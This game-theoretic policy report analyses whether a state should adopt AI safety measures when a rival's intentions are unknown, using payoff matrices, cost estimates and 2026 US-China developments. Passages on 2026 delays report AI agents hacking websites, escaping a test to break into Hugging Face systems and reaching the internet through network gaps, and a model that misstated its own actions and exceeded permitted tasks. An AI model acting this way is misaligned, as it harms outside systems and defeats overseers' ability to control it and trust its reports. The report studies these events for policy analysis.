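# Whether a State Should Pursue AI Safety When Its Rival's Intentions Are Unknown: A Game-Theoretic Analysis

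## The question and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Strategists used it during the Cold War to study arms races and nuclear deterrence. More recently, scholars have applied it to the competition between states, above all the United States and China, to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such a government has to decide how much money to spend, and how much delay to accept, to keep its own systems from causing a disaster. The right answer seems to depend on whether its rival would also hold back or would seize any lead and exploit it, since caution looks much riskier in the second case. Yet a rival's intentions are among the things a government knows least about.

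The events of 2026 give both sides reason to be unsure of the other's intentions. In June the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In September the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping called for the technology to remain under human control, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, but said the contest for supremacy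 would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. To Washington, Xi's appeal could equally be that of a government that wants mutual restraint or one that is behind and wants its rival to slow down. Beijing also has reason for doubt, because the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

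### The three-case argument

One argument holds that a state can choose safety without knowing its rival's intentions, because safety is the best choice against each of three types of rival. A cooperative rival prefers mutual restraint to racing and would not use a lead to subjugate others, so it will respond to safety with safety and both sides will gain. A self-destructive rival races with so little safety that its victory would probably end in catastrophe for everyone, itself included. Safety is then urgent, because the world has no margin left for a second careless developer. An adversarial rival would use a lead in AI to dominate the other state, which therefore needs AI that it can rely on and control to defend itself.

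Parts of this reasoning have already been published. Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that American safety measures might give the pro-safety camp in China more room. It also points out that a data centre secure enough to stop a hostile AI from hacking its way out will stop Chinese spies from hacking in.

The argument depends on a different premise for each type of rival. If the rival is cooperative, the benefit comes from its response, so it has to notice the safety measure and care about it. If the rival is self-destructive, much of the danger comes from the rival's AI, which a state doesn't make safer by taking care with its own systems. If the rival is an adversary, the argument assumes that making a system easier to control won't delay it. Whether these premises hold is partly a quantitative question.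 Game theory already gives an exact meaning to the argument's claim that one choice is best whatever the rival is like.

### Safety and catastrophe

This report uses "AI safety" in the sense Astral Codex Ten adopts: long-term worries about alignment (whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers meant it to have) and about hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). It leaves out other uses of the term, such as concerns about biased hiring software. A safety policy is a specified measure that lowers the chance that a state's own AI causes a catastrophe. Testing whether a new model can hack critical infrastructure is one example. Restraint is a safety policy of slowing or pausing AI development. A pause may lose a state the race, while a test may take only money and staff.

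The clearest definition of catastrophe comes from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models a possible moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, a race ends in a safe win, a safe loss (the rival wins and its system stays under control) or a catastrophe that is ruinous for all. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth less by W, the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, and it may exceed 1 because the collapse of civilisation would outweigh any strategic prize.

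Roussel and colleagues call C a public cost because a loss of control threatens both the developer and its rival. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the RAND research institute, also assume that a risky system developed by either country harms both. The dangers they list include people misusing the system to make biological or cyber weapons, a system that nobody controls, and instability between great powers. An engineered pathogen or a self-copying program could spread across borders. This has already happened on a small scale: The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, an American company, acknowledged that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche describes a second way the harm could spread. If a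 similar incident affected American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

Still, countries need not share the risk equally. Abraham and colleagues allow that one country may be better at shifting the risk to others, and a government that believed it was sheltered would have less reason to be careful.

### Best replies and dominance

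In game theory, a game has players, strategies and payoffs. The players here are a state and its rival. A player's strategies are the courses of action open to it, and its payoffs are numbers that rank the possible outcomes by its own preferences. In the table below, both states have the same two strategies. The first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
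|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If the rival shows restraint, the state gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If the rival races, the state gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is the best reply in both cases, which makes it strictly dominant: it does better than every alternative whatever the rival does. The rival's payoffs follow the same pattern, so it races too. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. Each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint.

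If the state's payoff of 4 is changed to 3, racing does as well as restraint when the rival restrains and still does better when the rival races. Game theorists call such a strategy weakly dominant because it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. "Dominant" on its own covers both weak and strict dominance, and the three-case argument requires only weak dominance.

Testing for dominance in such a table means comparing the state's own strategies within each column, where the rival's choice is fixed. It is easy to misread the table by comparing across columns instead. The state would much rather have a restrained rival than a racing one, but it does not choose the column.

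An analyst can just as easily leave something out of the payoffs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race over several rounds, nine on average. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which adds 1 to its progress, or Unsafe, which adds 1.5. Unsafe strictly dominates within a single round. At the end, however, the company faces a draw whose odds depend on how often it chose Unsafe, and if it fails, it loses everything it earned, including the prize. A strategy that dominates in every round may therefore be a bad one over the whole race. A state could make the same mistake if it counts the benefits of speed year by year but leaves out the catastrophe.

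### Four standard games

With two strategies on each side, a state faces four possible outcomes: both restrain, both race, it races alone, or it restrains alone. How the state ranks these outcomes determines what kind of game it is in. Four rankings come up often.

| Game | The state's ranking, best to worst | Best choice | What it would mean for two states building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone > both restrain > both race > restrain alone | Race, whatever the rival does | Both would gain from a mutual pause, and each would gain more by breaking it. |
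| Trust game (stag hunt) | both restrain > race alone > both race > restrain alone | Do what the rival does | Each would rather hold back together and races only for fear that the other will. |
| Deadlock | race alone > both race > both restrain > restrain alone | Race, whatever the rival does | Each prefers an open race to a mutual pause, so there is no bargain to strike. |
| Harmony | both restrain > race alone > restrain alone > both race | Restrain, whatever the rival does | Racing looks so dangerous that each holds back even if the other does not. |

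The payoffs in the earlier matrix form a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, as Abraham and colleagues recall, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it after a story about two suspects interrogated separately. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on classic games, includes a version for AI weapons. In it, a defence minister and a rival can both sign a verifiable limit on autonomous drones and keep rough parity. If the minister's state observes the limit while the rival secretly accelerates, the rival's swarms win regional dominance, which is the minister's worst outcome. The usual argument for racing to build powerful AI has the same structure. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* restates it as the belief that each side would prefer that nobody build powerful AI, but also prefers to build it whatever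 the other side does.

The trust game is also called the stag hunt, after a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone chasing rabbits, though all the hunters prefer the stag. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) applies the parable to the United States and China.

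A prisoner's dilemma and a failed trust game look the same from outside, because both states race in each, but they need different remedies. Reassurance doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing, can help. In a trust game, reassurance may be enough. If a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraining alone at 1, it does better to restrain whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If restraining alone is far worse, say −5 instead of 1, the state must be more than seven-eighths sure of its rival before restraint is the better choice. A state that prefers mutual restraint can therefore end up racing when it doubts its rival and the stakes are high.

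Nuclear strategists faced the same problem. According to Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, the economist Thomas Schelling assumed that both superpowers sought peaceful coexistence, but still concluded that the prisoner's dilemma described the standoff better than an assurance game (another name for the trust game), because the stakes were high and each side was unsure of the other's intentions. Amadae objects that this choice of model made it seem normal for a state seeking only security to want, above all, to exploit a peaceful rival. The objection seems right as a matter of method, because uncertainty about what a rival wants should be modelled by assigning probabilities to its possible aims, not by giving a state a preference for exploitation that it does not have.

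Players in a game of chicken rank the outcomes differently, and the worst is for both to press on. Babic and Wong describe the example in *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two teenagers race towards a cliff edge and both die if neither swerves. Two states also play different games over different issues. *GT-HarmBench* pairs races for new capabilities with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, so the United States and China might face a prisoner's dilemma over a pause and a stag hunt over testing standards. The two states may rank the outcomes differently from each other, and published models of the AI race differ on which ranking is realistic.

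### Private information and types

So far, each state has known the other's payoffs, which game theorists call complete information. Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that both countries in their model have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. The economist John Harsanyi thought it a major weakness of game theory that it dealt almost entirely with complete information, since people in real political and military situations often lack it.

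Incomplete information is a problem because it seems to lead to an endless regress. What Washington should do depends on what it thinks Beijing wants. It also depends on what Washington thinks Beijing believes about American aims, because if Beijing expects an American sprint, it will prepare for one. Beijing's beliefs about Washington's beliefs matter too, and so on.

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, ended the regress by imagining a lottery before the game that assigns each player a type from a list of possible types. Each player learns its own type but not the other's, and both know the lottery's probabilities. This turns ignorance about the rules of the game into ignorance about an earlier move by chance, which ordinary game theory can handle. Each player picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff, given its own type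 and the probabilities of the other's possible types. The method requires the players to share one set of probabilities, which is a strong assumption for two governments that distrust each other. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

In Harsanyi's theory, a player's type covers its preferences, its resources and its beliefs about the other players. He traced incomplete information to three sources: a player may not know what results its choices will produce, what the players want, or which strategies they have. The same ignorance can fall under more than one of these. For example, an army that does not know how many good guns its enemy has can say either that it does not know how much damage the enemy would do by firing half of them, or that it does not know whether the enemy could fire a thousand. The same is true of a state that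 does not know how many AI chips its rival has. When the question is a rival's intentions, it helps to reserve "type" for private preferences, which the other side can only estimate, and to count chips and engineers separately.

This framework shows exactly what the three-case argument would save a government. Let the state put probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ on a cooperative, a self-destructive and an adversarial rival, and let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the payoffs of some policy against each. The policy's expected payoff is

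q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + q₃u₃.

If safety does at least as well as the alternative against each of the three possible rivals, its expected payoff is at least as high whatever the probabilities, so the state doesn't need to estimate its rival's intentions. The estimate matters if safety does worse against even one possible rival, because the alternative is then the better choice under some probabilities.

### What a rival wants, can do and does

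Discussions of a rival's "intentions" tend to conflate its preferences, capabilities and actions, which often don't match. A state with the preferences of the trust game may race out of fear, even though it most wants a mutual pause. A state that wants to dominate may be unable to race at all. In the interview that The Straits Times reports, Bessent put China "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of chips. The argument's three cases also mix these categories to some extent, since "cooperative" and "adversarial" describe what a rival wants, while "self-destructive" describes how it behaves. A rival may behave self-destructively because it underrates the danger, even if it wants the same things as a cooperative rival. A single government could also be both adversarial and self-destructive.

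A rival's preferences affect both what it will do and how bad it would be for the state to lose to it. A safe loss to a cooperative rival may do little harm, so W is small, while a safe loss to an adversary may mean subordination, with W close to 1. The state's best response can therefore differ between two rivals that take the same action.

A policy can therefore be best against every type of rival without being best against every action. Suppose that in the trust game, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, only two rivals are possible: a cooperative one, which restrains by choice, and an adversarial one, which has too few chips to race. Against either, the state gets 4 from restraint and 3 from racing, so restraint is best against both types. But against a rival that races, the state gets only 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. If the adversary obtained enough chips to race, its type would not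 change, but restraint would no longer be the best policy against it.

A rival that reacts to what it sees produces the same gap even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first matrix, racing is the best reply to both restraint and racing. But if the rival watches the state and copies it, restraint brings the state 3, because the rival also restrains, while racing brings it 2, because the rival also races. The promise that a cooperative rival will reciprocate depends on this kind of reaction. Against a rival that cannot see what the state is doing, or has already decided what to do, racing gives the state a higher payoff.

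## Deciding what "pursuing safety" means and what it costs

In the games so far, a state either restrained itself or raced. A real government can fund safety research, require tests, slow its developers down or stop them altogether, and these measures have little in common except their purpose. One might be the best choice against every rival and another a bad choice, so anyone who claims that pursuing safety is best whatever the rival intends has to say which policy they mean.

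### A ladder of safety policies

The policies below range from those that leave AI development alone to one that stops it. The last column gives the alternative to which each policy is compared.

| Policy | What the state does | What it would do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Pays for work on keeping AI systems under control | Builds the same systems and spends the money elsewhere |
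| Testing and security before release | Makes developers test new models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft | Lets developers release a model as soon as it works |
| Slower development | Limits how fast developers may make their systems more capable | Lets them go as fast as they can |
| Conditional restraint | Slows or pauses for as long as the rival verifiably does the same | Races, or slows down, whatever the rival does |
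| Unilateral pause | Stops training more capable systems even if the rival carries on | Keeps training them |

People who argue about "AI safety" and the race with China often have different rows of this table in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing development without halting the training of models. His company, Anthropic, took the plan's first step alone by promising outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The later steps need agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then with governments such as China's. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Even Pause AI, which Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten calls the most extreme organisation in the field, mainly wants conditional restraint, in the form of an international pause under a treaty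 that China would also sign. The objection that a unilateral pause would hand China the lead may well be correct, but it does not apply to most of what campaigners ask for.

Companies reason about each other in the same way. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass human abilities. They argued that common standards would keep the more careful developers from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

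Conditional restraint is hard to rank by how much a state would lose, because the loss depends on the rival. If the rival refuses to hold back, the state races too, and loses only what it spent on preparation and whatever ground it gave up before it noticed the refusal. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), a mathematical model of an AI race, includes a player of this kind, which follows safety procedures in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. An opponent that skips those procedures therefore gets a head start of one round.

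Whether an option is dominant also depends on which other options the analysis includes. Suppose that testing new models beats releasing them untested against all three types of rival. Testing is dominant if those are the only two options. But if slower development is also an option, and it does better than testing against even one type, testing is no longer dominant.

### Resource cost and speed cost

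A safety policy's resource cost is any money, staff and computing power it uses without changing who wins the race. Its speed cost is any reduction it causes in P, the probability that the state develops the decisive AI system first.

In the model by Han and colleagues, careful developers pay a fee in every round and also move more slowly. In one example, a careful developer needs 100 rounds to finish and pays 1 in each, while a careless one moves 1.5 times as fast and finishes in about 67. The first to finish gets 10,000. The careful developer therefore pays at most 100 in fees, but loses the whole prize to a careless opponent who escapes disaster. When the race is short and the prize is large, the model's test of whether everyone would do better by being careful depends only on the speed gained by carelessness and the risk of disaster, not on the fee.

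Speed cost is the harder of the two to measure. An analyst has to estimate how much delay a policy causes and then how much that delay lowers P. The drop in P depends on the state's lead. Two months may hardly matter to a state that is two years ahead, but could decide the race for one that is six weeks ahead. How much the drop matters depends on W, the winner's advantage. If W is 0.8, a drop of two percentage points in P is a loss worth 0.016 of a safe victory, leaving aside the risk of catastrophe. Against a cooperative rival with a W of 0.1, the same drop is a loss worth 0.002.

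A safety measure that requires more resources can also slow development when those resources are scarce. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that check the company's models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and other misbehaviour. The monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they check. A company that can buy more chips can pay for the extra computing power, but one that already uses every chip it can get has to delay other work.

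Delays also differ in whether they slow research. A developer that withholds a finished model from customers loses revenue, but its research may not slow at all, because it can still use the model to help build the next one. A developer that postpones training, or keeps a new model from its own researchers, does slow down. Anthropic has done all three, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

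### When safety makes a system more useful

Some safety work improves the product. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model misstated what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. An army would want those faults fixed as much as a safety researcher would.

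Two economic arguments take this further. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI does more of the work, the human time needed to check it becomes the scarce resource, so companies that are good at checking can use output that others cannot trust. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies a similar idea to nations. Jackson argues that the benefits of advanced AI will arrive over many years and that accidents will reduce them, so a country that is not the first to build the technology could still overtake the one that is by managing the risks better. This argument applies to futures in which accidents are frequent but not catastrophic. If the first state to reach superintelligence can dominate the rest, the others may have no chance to catch up.

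Making a system more useful can also make it less safe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. The same persistence could lead it to continue without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance an agent's ability to push through obstacles against the need for it to stay within its limits.

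Some safety measures remove an ability from a model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, took material related to cyberattacks out of the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Moonshot said that it kept the model's general coding skills, and the model still beat its predecessor on the hacking test. A state that wanted AI for cyber operations would see the 9.5-point drop as a loss, and its defense might suffer too, since defenders also look for flaws. But Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the files that allow anyone to run and modify it. A state could release a weakened model and keep a stronger one for itself, in which case outsiders would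 bear most of the loss.

### Safety and capability as separate choices

Whether to pursue safety and whether to pursue capability are separate decisions, so a state has four options: both, only safety, only capability, or neither. Someone who accepts the three-case argument may conclude that a state should simply pursue both, but that advice treats the two decisions as one.

| | Invests in capability | Does not |
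|---|---|---|
| **Invests in safety** | Builds advanced AI and pays to keep it under control | Studies and tests AI but leaves the most advanced systems to others |
| **Does not** | Races with few precautions | Spends its money on other things and lives with what others build |

Comparing "both" with capability alone shows whether safety is worth adding to an AI programme. To judge whether the programme itself is worth having, a state has to compare "both" with safety alone. The results are particularly easy to misread when the rival seeks dominance, because the state then has one reason to want powerful AI and another to want that AI under control, and evidence for one doesn't support the other.

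If each programme is worth more than it costs against either kind of rival, and neither interferes with the other, a state that can afford both should buy both. If it can afford only one, it may need to know what its rival is like to choose between them. Suppose a safety programme costs 4 and a capability programme costs 8. Safety is worth 7 to the state against any rival, while capability is worth 9 against a cooperative rival and 14 against an adversary. With a budget of 12 or more, the state does best to buy both, gaining 4 against the cooperative rival and 9 against the adversary. With a budget of 10, it can buy only one. Safety then gains it 3 against either rival, while capability gains it 1 against the cooperative rival and 6 against the adversary, so safety is the better choice against the cooperative rival and capability is better against the adversary.

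A government would more likely trim both programmes than drop one, but the best mix would still depend on the rival. It could also raise more money, but that would ease only some shortages. Advanced chips are in limited supply, as are people who can judge whether an AI system has done what its makers wanted. Catalini and colleagues treat human time as a fixed budget for this reason.

The two programmes can also help each other. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that location tags on chips would help governments monitor an international pause and make it easier to stop chip smuggling to China. Such a measure is worth more to a state with a capability programme to protect. A state can also test its models while building them as fast as it can, but if pursuing safety means joining a pause, it cannot do both.

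### The dispute over testing rules

Alexander's November 2025 essay estimates what testing rules cost. He considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. Broadly, these would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons. A developer whose model can do either would have to tell the government.

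He puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. A company would pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million. He expects training OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would be at most about 0.1% of the total. People who work at AI companies told him that the main burdens would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He expects the next demands to be outside audits and location checks on chips, which might add another 1%. By his count, the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, so after a 2% rise in costs it could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's biggest.

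Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, his 2% comes to between three and six days. Letting China buy advanced American chips would do far more damage. He cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this would cut the advantage to about twofold, which on the same scale would erase about 70% of the lead.

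The estimate is rough because Alexander guessed the two nonprofits' budgets and the tenfold correction comes from informal conversations. The percentage is small partly because the training run is so expensive. The same $25 million would be 5% of a run that cost $500 million.

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion, because he thinks a company cannot separate compliance from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by much more than that. Rules also affect a company's culture, its legal risks and the people it can hire. If AI starts to improve itself, a slower cycle of trial and revision could matter far more than the price of the tests.

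Krishnan also argues that Alexander is right only in some futures. He lists five uncertainties: how fast AI takes off, how hard alignment is, how many developers share the lead, how much regulation slows them, and how soon China catches up. Giving each four possible settings produces 1,024 combinations. He asked the AI model Claude to assign probabilities to them, and offers the result as an aid to intuition rather than a forecast. If AI improves itself, the race is close and the rules slow American developers, he expects disaster. If America keeps a large lead in computing power, the same rules may do it almost no harm.

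The Facebook comparison shows that a department's share of the staff is a poor guide to its full cost, but it does not provide an estimate of that cost. Alexander's 1% already includes a tenfold allowance for complexity and delay, so the two men disagree about whether ten is enough. By Alexander's conversion, the rules would have to raise training costs by between 10% and 21% to shorten America's lead by a month. That is roughly five to ten times his final figure of 2%, a large but conceivable error. Alexander considers the possibility that ten rules accumulate, each adding 10% to costs. Compounded, they would shorten the lead by five to ten months.

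Krishnan also regards a good deal of safety work as ordinary engineering, which developers would do anyway and call "product". This makes the cost of a safety rule harder to define, because only work that companies would not have done without the rule counts towards its costs and benefits.

### What the delays of 2026 cost

Safety rules can also cause delay, which an estimate made only in computing power leaves out. If a rule holds back a training run for two weeks, the developer loses those two weeks even if the tests use little computing power. During 2026 the leading American developers began to report delays of this kind.

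OpenAI's came mostly after accidents. In July its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI reported that it had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company said the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the network controls, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. People Matters reports that Altman and Brockman later acknowledged that the September pause had hurt the company's competitive position.

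Not all of this delay should be attributed to safety. OpenAI stopped work because its earlier precautions had failed, and better isolation of its test systems might have prevented some of the lost weeks. A fair estimate of how much early security work slows development would subtract the time lost to the stoppages it prevents, and the work could turn out to save time overall.

Release delays have been longer, though they have taken up less research time. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept refining the underlying model and released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers waited some weeks beyond the planned October launch. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of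 a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

Anthropic has also slowed development itself. It delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Each wait probably delays progress by less than 14 days, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, notes that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when the training starts. It also cites the company's filing to investors, which warned that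 safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors. Anthropic had legal reasons to word that warning carefully, so the filing is better evidence than the announcement of whether the company expects safety measures to slow it down. The filing does not estimate by how much.

Each of these delays applies to a single company. When Anthropic waits six weeks, OpenAI can keep going, so America's chance of building the decisive system first may barely change even if Anthropic's falls sharply. A national rule would slow all American companies, leaving their order much the same, and the country as a whole would lose time to China.

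### The price of slowing down or pausing

There are only projections for national slowdowns. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not benefit from following American developers closely, for instance by training on the output of American models or adopting methods that American companies have already proved. It projects that if the United States limited what goes into development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

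tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, also separate the abilities China has built with its own chips, talent and data from those it owes to the United States. The present gap, they argue, matters less than what the gap would become during a slowdown. This makes the speed cost smaller than the length of the delay suggests, provided that China really does depend on American progress as much as ChinaTalk estimates.

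It is also unclear how much of its lead a state can safely give up. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

The 1 to 2% estimate for testing rules is almost no help in judging how far a unilateral pause would set a state back. Testing takes a small share of each training run, and that share need not grow over time, whereas a pause stops the runs altogether and sets the state back further every month. If AI is also speeding up AI research, each month of delay leaves a wider gap in ability than it once did. The company halts of 2026 are also a poor guide, because they lasted between 11 days and a few weeks and rival developers kept working.

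Based on ChinaTalk's figures, a one-year unilateral pause would put the United States several months behind China if Chinese developers kept up their present pace. If they lost everything they gain from following American work, the United States might end the pause barely ahead. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By his own rule, a slowdown that long would probably need China's cooperation.

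## Testing safety against cooperative, self-destructive and adversarial rivals

Testing rules might shorten the United States' lead by a few days, and a one-year unilateral pause might erase it. Whether a state should accept either loss depends on how much safer the policy makes it and how bad it would be to lose to its rival. A single formula can combine these quantities, which lets an analyst check the three-case argument.

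### The payoff of a race

The formula comes from Roussel and colleagues. Let s be the probability that the state's system causes no catastrophe if the state wins, and let r be the same probability for the rival's system if the rival wins. Winning is worth

V = s − (1 − s)C,

because the state gets a safe victory, worth 1, with probability s and otherwise suffers a catastrophe that costs C. Losing is worth

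L = r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C,

because a safe loss is worth 1 − W. The state wins with probability P, so its expected payoff is

PV + (1 − P)L.

Zero on this scale is a safe loss in a winner-take-all race. The state's own policy changes s and possibly P. The rival's character affects r, which depends on how carefully the rival builds, and W, which depends on what it would do if it won. Both r and W appear only in L.

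In the original model, a state either pauses (s = 1) or races (s = 0.85). Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. In data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of permanent loss of human control. Roussel and colleagues suggest extending the model with a middle option, in which a state keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety. Testing rules and safety research are both examples of this option. The calculations below therefore apply the formula to a policy that raises s from 0.85 to 0.95, which cuts the risk from 15% to 5%.

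The formula leaves out a policy's resource cost, which can be subtracted from the expected payoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the winner of a race a similar payoff and subtracts the cost of its investment, which the winner pays whether or not its AI turns out to be aligned.

### The three rivals in numbers

The numbers from here on are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Suppose C is 2, so that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The policy then raises the value of winning from 0.55 (0.85 − 0.15 × 2) to 0.85 (0.95 − 0.05 × 2).

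| Rival | r | W | L, the value of losing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Self-destructive | 0.60 | 0.2 | −0.32 |
| Adversarial | 0.85 | 1.5 | −0.725 |

The cooperative rival is as careful as the state would be under the policy, and its victory would do the state little harm. The self-destructive rival wants to dominate no more than the cooperative one does, but its victory carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. That is low for a rival whose victory would "probably" end in disaster, and a higher figure changes a later result. The adversarial rival is about as careful as the state is without the policy. If it won safely, the state's payoff would be −0.5.

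Here W is set at 1.5, above the maximum of 1 that Roussel and colleagues allow, because a defeated state might lose more than its share of the gains. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, warns that coming second "could mean annihilation" if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "trampling" to mean a state's use of AI to threaten another country's survival. Catalini and colleagues define a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so security becomes negative if the rival gets far enough ahead.

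There are also good reasons to think W is smaller. Patell and Guest doubt that such dominance is technically possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that rivals could hold a leader back with cyberattacks or the threat of them. Their payoff table therefore lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, equal to that of mutual restraint. Assuming an adversary with W at 1.5 is thus pessimistic, but an argument meant to cover every rival has to include this case.

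### Safety without a speed cost

Suppose first that the policy leaves P unchanged. Write V₀ for the value of winning without the policy and V₁ for its value with the policy. The state's payoff is PV₀ + (1 − P)L without it and PV₁ + (1 − P)L with it. Subtracting one from the other removes L, and the gain is

P(V₁ − V₀).

At P = 0.5 that is half of 0.30, or 0.15, against every rival.

| Rival | Payoff without the policy | Payoff with it | Gain |
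|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.605 | 0.755 | 0.15 |
| Self-destructive | 0.115 | 0.265 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial | −0.0875 | 0.0625 | 0.15 |

The policy is therefore strictly dominant as long as the resources it uses are worth less than 0.15, or 15% of the value of a safe victory. The result doesn't depend on the values chosen for r and W, because both drop out along with L. It holds for any rival, as long as the state has some chance of winning and the policy doesn't change that chance.

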